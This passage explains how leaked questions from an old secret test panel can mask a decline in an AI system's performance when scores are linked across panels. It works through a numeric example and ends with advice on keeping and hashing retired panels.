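Leaked questions do more damage to a link than noise does. Suppose the healthy system would have scored 58% on the old panel and 63% on the new one, as before. By the time the new panel is ready, the system has lost four points, but leaked answers have added four to its score on the old panel:

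| | Old panel | New panel | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy system | 58% | 63% | 5 points |
| Declined system, old questions leaked | 58% | 59% | 1 point |

The tester sees only the second row. The old score matches the baseline, so the system seems healthy, and the measured offset is one point. From then on, the tester converts 59% on the new panel to 58% on the old scale and reports no change, when the correct offset would have given 54%. A longer overlap would only estimate the same wrong offset more precisely, and every later comparison would still miss the four-point decline.

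The tester should therefore prepare the next panel early and link the two panels while the old questions are still secret. If a leak is already possible, the tester can calculate the offset from the reserve questions, or run both panels on a version of the system that predates the leak, if the provider still offers one. A retired panel that hasn't leaked is worth keeping secret, because rerunning it gives a direct comparison with the original baseline, without the errors from linking panels. But outsiders can't check the panel against its hash until the tester publishes the questions, which ends its use as a secret test. Hashing each half of the panel separately from the start would let the tester publish one half for checking and keep the other for reruns.
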